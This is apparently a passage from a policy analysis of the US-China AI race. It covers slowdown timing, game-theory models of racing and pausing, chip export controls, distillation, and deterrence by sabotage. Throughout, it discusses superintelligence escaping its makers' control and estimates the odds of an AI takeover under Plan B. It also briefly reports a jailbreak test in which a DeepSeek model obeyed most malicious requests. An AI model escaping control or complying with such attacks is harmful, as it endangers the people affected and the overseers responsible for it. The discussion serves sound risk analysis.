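Many safety rules hardly slow anyone down. Scott Alexander has calculated that current rules reduce the American advantage over China by only 1–2%, which would be four to seven days of a one-year lead. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation would make China win the race. It does not show that a real slowdown would have so little effect on the lead, because current rules leave development almost untouched, whereas a rule that moved most research compute to customers would be meant to delay it.

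The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes preparing for a slowdown without starting one yet. Its plan for automated AI research has 23 recommendations, meant to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, defences against misuse, or new uses of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

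Much of the preparation would give the government more knowledge and skill. IFP wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI. The centre would write the guidelines, including the thresholds, and could place staff inside the frontier companies. Intelligence agencies would watch Chinese AI development more closely. IFP also wants to lengthen the American lead by tightening export controls and better protecting model weights, partly to allow more time to manage the risks. It warns that rules that bind only American companies may put them at a disadvantage, and it wants to avoid policies that systematically penalise the more cautious country.

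This approach gives up almost none of the lead until there is a clear reason to, but it relies on the government noticing an acceleration in time. IFP expects that one could come quickly and with little warning. Current measurements already conflict. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities have been growing faster since its recent Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. A threshold based on the speed of progress might be crossed on one measure and not on the other.

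### Early and late delay

A country can use up its lead only once, so it matters when it slows down. The AI Futures Project considers delay most valuable late in the takeoff, partly because capable AI can then help with safety research. If that help made a team three times as productive, a month of delay at that stage would allow as much research as three months earlier on. Late in the takeoff, researchers can also study systems much like the ones they fear. Starting restrictions sooner mainly delays the Automated Coder and adds less time to the takeoff itself.

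An early national slowdown may therefore waste time that the country will need later. Suppose China needs twelve months to catch up and copies nothing in the meantime. If the United States pauses for eight months while AI is still fairly weak, its lead will be only four months when AI begins to surpass human experts. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position, but prefers adjusting the speed as conditions change.

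The AI Futures Project replies that going at full speed may not preserve the lead either. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined government's spies. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards, erasing a lead of several months. Slowing down while the companies improved their security could leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters most. Chinese companies would also have less to copy if American companies advanced more slowly, so each month of slowing down would shorten the lead by less than a month.

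This reply works only if security improves during the slowdown. It has plenty of room to improve, since researchers from a security start-up broke into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026. But defending a company against a state is much harder than keeping out a start-up. Westover also mentions the opposite strategy of continuing until AI can help secure the companies' systems, and pausing then. That would preserve more of the lead, but the companies would meanwhile be developing more valuable secrets behind weak defences.

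A country also has political reasons to start early. A government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed level when more dangerous systems arrive. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. Other governments also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a country that gives something up now shows that it is serious. Early restraint may therefore be worth more as a step towards an agreement than as a source of time for research.

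In August the AI Futures Project's members disagreed about whether to impose strong limits immediately, but all supported trying moderate ones. They suggested starting with a rule that reserved 5–20% of compute for published safety research. By December Lifland was presenting an immediate pause as the group's view.

The worry about wasted time is strongest for a long early pause that China ignores, and weak for a trial that takes a few weeks and lets the government learn how to audit a company. It also matters less if the takeoff is near. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2027, the earliest of the group's median forecasts, a slowdown that starts now would be only a few months early.

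### One company on its own

A single company has much less room to slow down than a country does. Its closest competitors are usually other American companies, which can hire the same people and buy the same chips. If it stops, they will build the country's most advanced systems, and its safety team will soon be studying less advanced ones. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a coordinated pause.

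Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It has begun working with outside evaluators, and it has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

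Anthropic is also postponing a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The delay is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

One company's restraint has more effect if it changes what other companies do. In his second essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, which speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this approach does more harm than good, because Anthropic's example also encourages its competitors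 to race towards superintelligence, and even its best safety practices are far from adequate.

Some people at competing companies also want to slow down. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies have shared safety standards. Each company would still need to know that the others were not secretly continuing at their old pace. The audited compute reports that Larsen and Dean propose could show this, and companies could start publishing them before any law required it.

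## The case that self-interest could end the race without a treaty

If superintelligence built in haste would probably escape its makers' control, winning the race is worth very little. A government that expected to be destroyed as a result might hold back for its own sake, even without a treaty. Several recent papers argue that the United States and China could stop racing for this reason. The usual reply is that each would still rather take the risk itself than let its rival take it and win.

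In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, the disagreement is about how each government ranks four outcomes: both stop, both race, it races alone, or it stops alone.

### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China are equally matched, and each can race to superintelligence or stop. The numbers are illustrative. Winning is worth 100 to a country, losing 40, and a catastrophe 0 to both. If both stop, they build AI later, once it is safe, and each has an even chance of winning, so stopping together is worth 70 to each. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. Each cell below gives the value to the United States first and to China second.

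In the first version, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do, because competition makes them careless.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 70, 70 | 32, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 32 | 42, 42 |

The United States does better by racing whether China stops (80 against 70) or races (42 against 32). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 42, although both could have had 70 by stopping. Neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless there is a penalty for breaking it. People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma therefore think ending it requires an enforceable agreement.

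If the risk of a joint race rises to 60%, only the last cell changes, but the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| Chicken | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 70, 70 | 32, 80 |
| **US races** | 80, 32 | 28, 28 |

If the race is a game of chicken, a country that is sure its rival will race prefers to stop. One of the two may well stop without any agreement, but each wants the other to do it, and both may keep racing too long. Even if one stops, that does little to slow the global frontier, because the other continues.

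In the last version, a race carries a 40% risk whether one country runs it or two.

| Stag hunt | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 70, 70 | 24, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, 24 | 42, 42 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch only a hare alone. In a race modeled on this game, each country wants to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Once both have stopped, neither gains by starting again, so nobody has to enforce the pause. Each only has to be confident that the other is really stopping. A treaty could give them that confidence, but so might a public announcement followed by visible restraint.

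The heads of two AI companies described preferences like these at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### Why stopping alone rarely pays

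The case for self-interest would be strongest if a country gained by stopping even while its rival raced. In the example, a country that stops alone gets 40 if it survives, and it faces a 20% risk from the rival's race, so its expected payoff is 32. If it races too and survives, it has an even chance of getting 100 or 40, so its expected payoff is 70 multiplied by its chance of survival. When the risk from both countries racing is 40%, that payoff is 42, so a government that believed the risk was this high would still race. Stopping alone is better only when the risk from both racing is above about 54%.

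Even that result assumes that the rival's project becomes much safer once it has no competitor. If the rival working alone is as dangerous as both countries racing, stopping is worth 40 times the chance of survival and racing is worth 70 times that chance. Racing is then the better choice at every level of risk short of certain catastrophe, because a country that stops gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When coming second means a substantial loss, the players in that model race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

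A country left alone in the race might well be more careful, since no rival is about to overtake it. But many people who fear superintelligence think nobody yet knows how to control it, and a developer with more time may still not learn how in time to prevent harm. The more a government believes this, the less it can expect quitting the race to make its rival's project safe.

Fear is more likely to restrain a country when its rival has already stopped. Racing alone is then worth 100 multiplied by the chance of survival, while staying stopped is worth 70, so the country does better by staying stopped if racing alone carries a risk above 30%. This holds even if racing alone is as dangerous as racing together. Self-interest is therefore much more likely to keep a joint pause going than to make one country start it alone.

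### A moratorium that each state would want

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model, in which two states each choose to race or to pause. Philosophers at KU Leuven wrote it with co-authors, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In this model, a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe gives each state a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than anything a state could win. A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, the technological uncertainty. When σ is small, a state with even a slight lead in capability is almost certain to win.

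Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then does better by pausing under these conditions:

- if its rival pauses, when C ≥ (W/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1
- if its rival races, when C ≥ (*s*W/(1 − *s*)) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

The table gives some values from these formulas. A cost of 1 means that a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good.

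| Situation | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal states, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Equal states, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Leader with a 90% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | always | C above 1.0 |
| Follower in that same race | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

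Roussel and colleagues divide the results into four worlds. For the equal states in the first row, a cost below 1.6 leads to Preemption, in which both race. A cost between 1.6 and 8.9 leads to Trust, a stag hunt, and a cost above 8.9 leads to Safe Harmony, in which each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. In the last two rows, if the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses out of fear and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

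The United States is the leader, so Subversion is the result that should worry Americans who want to slow down first. It is not inevitable, because above 3.7 the leader pauses in any case and the follower then prefers to pause too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also gives more reason for hope about followers. In its model, a follower that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

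The model's weak point is its definition of "pause", which allows a state that pauses to win. With equal states and the values in the first row, the pausing state has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races. Pausing alone therefore reduces the risk a little, because the more careful state may win. As in the simpler example, if the pausing state could not win, its pause would leave the risk at 15% and forfeit the prize, so no value of C would make pausing alone worthwhile. The model is a good argument for developing AI more carefully than one's rival, but a weaker one for stopping.

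The model's other simplifications matter less for a joint pause. It assumes that the states choose only once, that they consider catastrophe equally bad, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more players. They also suggest that in a longer game, a state would pause until another month of safety work was worth less than getting ahead.

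### What rivals need to know about each other

A joint pause without a treaty depends on what each side can see, and findings from research on races seem to conflict on this point. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which information about capabilities increases the danger. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between them. The illustrative example above uses these payoffs multiplied by 100, with an enmity of 0.6.

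With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, and is also 67% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, but knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only their own. If enmity and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that compete over a dangerous military technology. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance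 of victory. It also finds that information about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because states compete less if they discover they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close.

In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes from firms seeing too little of what their rivals do. Two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end the profits of both. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If detection is slow enough, both may race until disaster strikes. Each would also prefer to stop second, after it has proof that the other has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can even make an early stop harder to sustain,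 because the wait for that proof is shorter.

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether their rivals have stopped and can respond. An outside monitor could report that a country had stopped training new models without revealing how good its best model was. In practice, it would be hard to reveal one without the other, since companies advertise their results and spies look for both.

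A later paper lets firms change speed whenever they like. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research moves forward at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the fastest speed at which AI can advance, and danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race from the point where AI and safety are level:

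- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last and the firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety research.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and an endless race is not.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1 if safety research moves at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 if it moves at nine tenths of full speed. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

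In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the leader slows down and the follower does the same once it has caught up, both advance safely together, though the leader has lost its lead. If the follower keeps racing, the leader would have done better not to slow down. In one example with a small lead, however, slowing down while the follower races on costs the leader only about 1.5% of its expected profits.

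Secrecy makes pacing less stable. If a firm can hide its progress for some time before releasing a model, it can race unseen and build a lead that lasts after its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for evaluators inside the companies who would report on unreleased models. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, the two governments could both hold back in the middle range without a court or sanctions, because each would fear restarting the race. Each would still need a way to see what the other was doing, and how well they could do that without inspectors is a separate problem.

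### How much the winner would gain

In all these models, restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or the race itself does more harm. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the paper, the race increases the threats of great-power war and loss of control, which makes it a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt. Mutual restraint is then the only sound strategy for a rational state.

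The more a country seems likely to gain from winning the AI race, the greater the danger of war, and the less sure the country can be of surviving to benefit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have sometimes attacked first when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States or China would attack a nuclear power over something that looked harmless, but think an attack more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

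In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing on the same grounds its supporters use to defend it, national self-interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. On their definition, a country races to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before others, which means avoiding rules that slow it down and trying to slow its competitors. They dispute that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, partly because a rival could steal the winner's work through espionage and soon have the same technology.

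In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI, unlike the space race, has no finish line. A country that pulls ahead has an advantage only until its rivals copy its advances. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer or disable its rival, and few people who talk about winning the race openly propose that.

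If this is right, losing is much less bad than in the illustrative example. Suppose losing is worth 80 instead of 40. If the rival's solo race carries a 20% risk, stopping alone is then better than racing once the joint risk is above about 29%, down from 54%. Once the rival has stopped, staying stopped is better than racing if a solo race carries a risk above 10%, down from 30%. Stopping alone is still never better if the rival's solo race is as dangerous as a joint one.

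The argument is convincing for ordinary commercial competition, but much less so for the takeoff. Arbel and Tokson accept that AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead. They doubt that it will, because returns to research usually diminish and because limited hardware and electricity would slow its progress. They wrote this in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei says began in the summer. If the last step to superintelligence took two months, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario without a deal, a developer with a six-month lead could win the race by getting there before its rival had copied anything.

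### Whether China is racing

The case for racing also depends on somebody else being in the race, or joining it soon. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, questioned this in testimony to a US House committee, saying that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy (Chan, 2026). The two national programmes he cited, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the more recent AI Plus Initiative, are about putting AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices.

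The gap between Chinese and American spending on AI fits this account. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese AI developers, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. However, Chan explains that Chinese companies have less capital and that American export controls keep them short of chips, which accounts for part of the gap. A country that wanted to race but could not get the chips would also concentrate on cheap models and practical uses.

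Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, cited that roadmap as a reason not to pause. The Chinese government is also supporting an effort to make the country self-sufficient in chips. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project. Its declared purpose is independence from American suppliers, but the chips could one day be used in an AI race.

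Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that even the United States has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that people associated with the United States created nearly all the talk of a Chinese race for superintelligence. They also cite a contrary NBC News report from October 2025 that superintelligence was becoming a topic of discussion in China.

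On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government has not made superintelligence a national goal. That makes China more likely to accept mutual restraint, since it would not be giving up a goal it had committed to. But even without a government decision to race, Chinese companies could take the lead if the United States stopped, because they are only months behind and improve their models for commercial reasons.

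China's aims can also change. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race may cause one, because each country sees the other's investment as hostile and invests more in response. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could show it isn't hostile by sharing what it learns about keeping AI under control, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. No country gains from a rival losing control of a superintelligence, so the United States could do this without getting anything in return.

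### Leaders who do not believe the risk is high

The most serious objection to this approach is that governments act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be too low. Suppose American leaders think that a solo race carries a 2% risk and a joint race 5%. In the illustrative example, if China stopped, they would value racing at 98 and stopping at 70. If China raced, they would value racing at about 67 and stopping at 39. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever China did, even if the real risk were many times higher.

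American officials often talk as if they held such views. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" between AI and humans. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. Kokotajlo has a similar impression of China's leaders.

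Some leaders might accept the risk and race anyway. During the Cold War, some Americans preferred the danger of nuclear war to defeat by communism. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In the example, such officials would put the value of losing the race close to 0. At a value of 0, a country whose rival had stopped would keep to the pause only if racing alone carried a risk above 50%.

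Roussel and colleagues reply that fear of AI is growing. They cite a 2025 poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This shows that concern has spread, but not that governments now rate the harm from a catastrophe above the model's thresholds. Policy has also moved the other way. They cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to report safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it soon after taking office.

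In a stag hunt, each government has to be afraid and also believe that the other is afraid. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that each suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster, even when neither is that type and both would have stopped together. An accident that both governments saw would therefore achieve more than a private warning from American scientists to the president, because each government would know what the other had learned.

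## The case for slowing rivals by denial or threat

Even if a government dismisses the danger of superintelligence, its rivals may be able to slow its AI development without an agreement. They can deny it the chips and tools it needs, or threaten to sabotage its most advanced AI projects. The United States has restricted chip exports to China under three successive administrations, while deterrence by sabotage is still a proposal.

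### Chips, tools and copied models

American companies design the most capable AI chips and rely on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to help make them. A few governments can therefore control the supply. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China and, with its allies, sales of the machines that make them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

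The limits on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace the missing chips with its own. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot yet make high-bandwidth memory, an essential part, in large quantities. Anthropic wants tighter rules on older machines and on servicing them.

Some of the best chips reach China anyway. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. The scale of the smuggling is still unclear. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony,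 Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions left unanswered by the hearing.

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

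Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is another way around the controls. It lets a Chinese company obtain some of the results of American research without repeating the work. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Distillation is hard to prevent because a company that sells access to a model has to give its customers answers. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal and to help American companies share information about offenders. It expects chip controls to help too, since a company still needs compute to train on the answers it collects.

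The most drastic defence is to withhold the model itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the order the first American export control on an AI model. They point out that such a ban also bars many of the engineers who build the models, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. The government later reversed the order.

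### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls. The company expects AI capable of transforming the economy and the military balance by 2028. It describes two ways the competition could look by then, depending on what American policymakers do in 2026.

In the first scenario, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, restricts remote access and curbs distillation. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese AI companies compete only in a small group of autocracies. The United States and its allies have better cyber defences and more leverage over China in talks about AI and trade.

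In the second scenario, the gaps in the export controls stay open or the US government loosens the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than the United States, both in its economy and in its armed forces, and Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres across poorer countries. China can spare the chips for these data centres because it meets demand at home with American chips that its companies have bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad.

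Anthropic wants the first outcome mainly because it does not trust the Chinese Communist Party with the most capable AI. It also argues that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It is also worried about Chinese safety practices. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

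The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months, but it does explain why the lead might grow. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and its models can then help design their successors. Anthropic cites a study suggesting that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI companies. But in the two scenarios the measures either all succeed or all fail, so the paper doesn't show what partial success would achieve. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since many of the restrictions would fall on its competitors.

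### A longer lead or a slower frontier

Even if everything in the first scenario came true, AI would not arrive any later, because American companies would keep improving their models as fast as before and only China would fall behind. Denial would slow the global frontier only if the United States used its larger lead to slow down too.

Suppose tighter controls raised China's catch-up time from six months to eighteen. If American companies continued at full speed, the controls would not delay the global frontier. If the United States paused for a year, the frontier would not advance during that year, and China would still be behind at the end of it. Without the tighter controls, the same pause would delay the frontier by only six months, and China would end the year ahead.

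Denying China AI chips might even speed up frontier AI development. The chips are scarce, so many of those China cannot buy probably go to American AI companies.

Some proposals connect building a lead with slowing down. Amodei argues in the essay on pacing he published later in 2026 that the length of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The Institute for Progress wants a longer lead partly to gain time for managing the risks, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. But a government that has worked hard to build a lead would still have to choose to use it for slowing down. Kokotajlo's warning that a country in front easily persuades itself that things are going well applies here too.

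### Have the controls worked?

Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial has backfired. After three years of tightening restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. They suspect the controls forced Chinese companies to develop cheap, open models that depend less on American technology. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of usage in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. This popularity is weak evidence of how close China is to the frontier, because people often choose a model for its low price.

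Anthropic replies that China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before the controls began. It also cites Chinese executives who say their main constraint is a shortage of compute. One of them said that supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect, and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

When the United States approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than any Chinese makers offered, the Chinese government discouraged its AI companies from buying it, to steer demand towards domestic chips. Both sides can cite this response. Graylin and Rosenwasser take it as a sign that China is not in an all-out race. It also suggests that lifting the controls would not end China's drive for self-reliance, though China may have learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers.

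Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the export controls. There is fairly good evidence that they restrict Chinese compute, but much weaker evidence that they have lengthened the American lead, partly because some restricted chips still reach China and partly because Chinese companies can copy advances they lack the resources to make themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain the leader in AI as well as the follower. The paper calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. A state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

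The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a superintelligence would endanger its builder's rivals whether or not the builder kept control of it. The rivals would therefore probably threaten to disrupt the project, and the threat alone might stop it.

Even a government that does not fear losing control of superintelligence has reason to stop its rival from building it first. China has the strongest reason to make such a threat because it is behind. If American leaders believed the threat, frontier AI development might slow worldwide without an agreement, even if they had no wish for restraint themselves.

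The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma show when a threat of sabotage is believable. Suppose both countries have stopped, which is worth 70 to each, and the United States considers racing alone, which would be worth 80 to it and 32 to China. Chinese sabotage would return both to 70, unless it started a war, which would be worth 0 to each. China does better by carrying out its threat if the chance of war is below about 54%. If the American government expects China to do so, it does better by not racing.

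If sabotage works only half the time, China still gains from trying it when the chance of it starting a war is below about 37%. But the threat of sabotage would deter the United States only if that chance was above about 7%. Leaving aside the cost of damaged equipment, unreliable sabotage deters a rival only because it might start a war.

The threat also has to come in time. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, in data centres that may look much like those serving customers. Two governments could easily disagree about when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. Sabotage would not end a programme for good, since a determined government could rebuild and would probably concentrate its remaining chips in one project.

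Critics worry that the scheme would encourage attacks. Defenders reply in part that the danger exists whether or not anyone endorses the scheme. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the original argument as a forecast that great powers will use force to keep rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance, and calls for measures to make the standoff more stable. If the forecast is right, clear warnings are safer than surprise. But if the two governments would otherwise have tolerated each other's projects, preparing for sabotage could create the hostility it is meant to manage.

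Deterrence can also support an agreement. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, an idea it credits to Hendrycks, and keeps export controls and sabotage in reserve in case either country refuses. Plan A includes a provision for destroying data centres if it collapses, which Mowshowitz describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as a version of the deterrence scheme. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. Another option is to build the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that destroying them would kill no one and be less likely to start a war.

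### Plan B

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan B, the United States regulates its own companies and uses its lead to work on safety, as in Plan C, but also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage. It could do this from the start or after negotiations failed. In the earlier version that Marsh describes, the government works with AI projects willing to cooperate, sabotages the others, and uses the most capable AI systems it can still control to do the safety research. Unlike mutual deterrence, Plan B leaves the United States free to keep advancing.

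Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 50% under Plan B, only slightly better than the 45% under American regulation alone. These estimates exclude the risk of war. If Plan B added a 10% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both war and takeover would fall to 45%.

Marsh's main objection is that Plan B has no good ending. The United States could use its lead to impose its will on China and everyone else. To gain that power sooner, it might hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust. China might see either coming and escalate, possibly to a world war. Or the two countries could make a deal after all, when the stakes were higher and each had more reason to suspect the other. Marsh also expects that a national struggle would concentrate power at home, because leaders could cite security as a reason to keep the best models secret.

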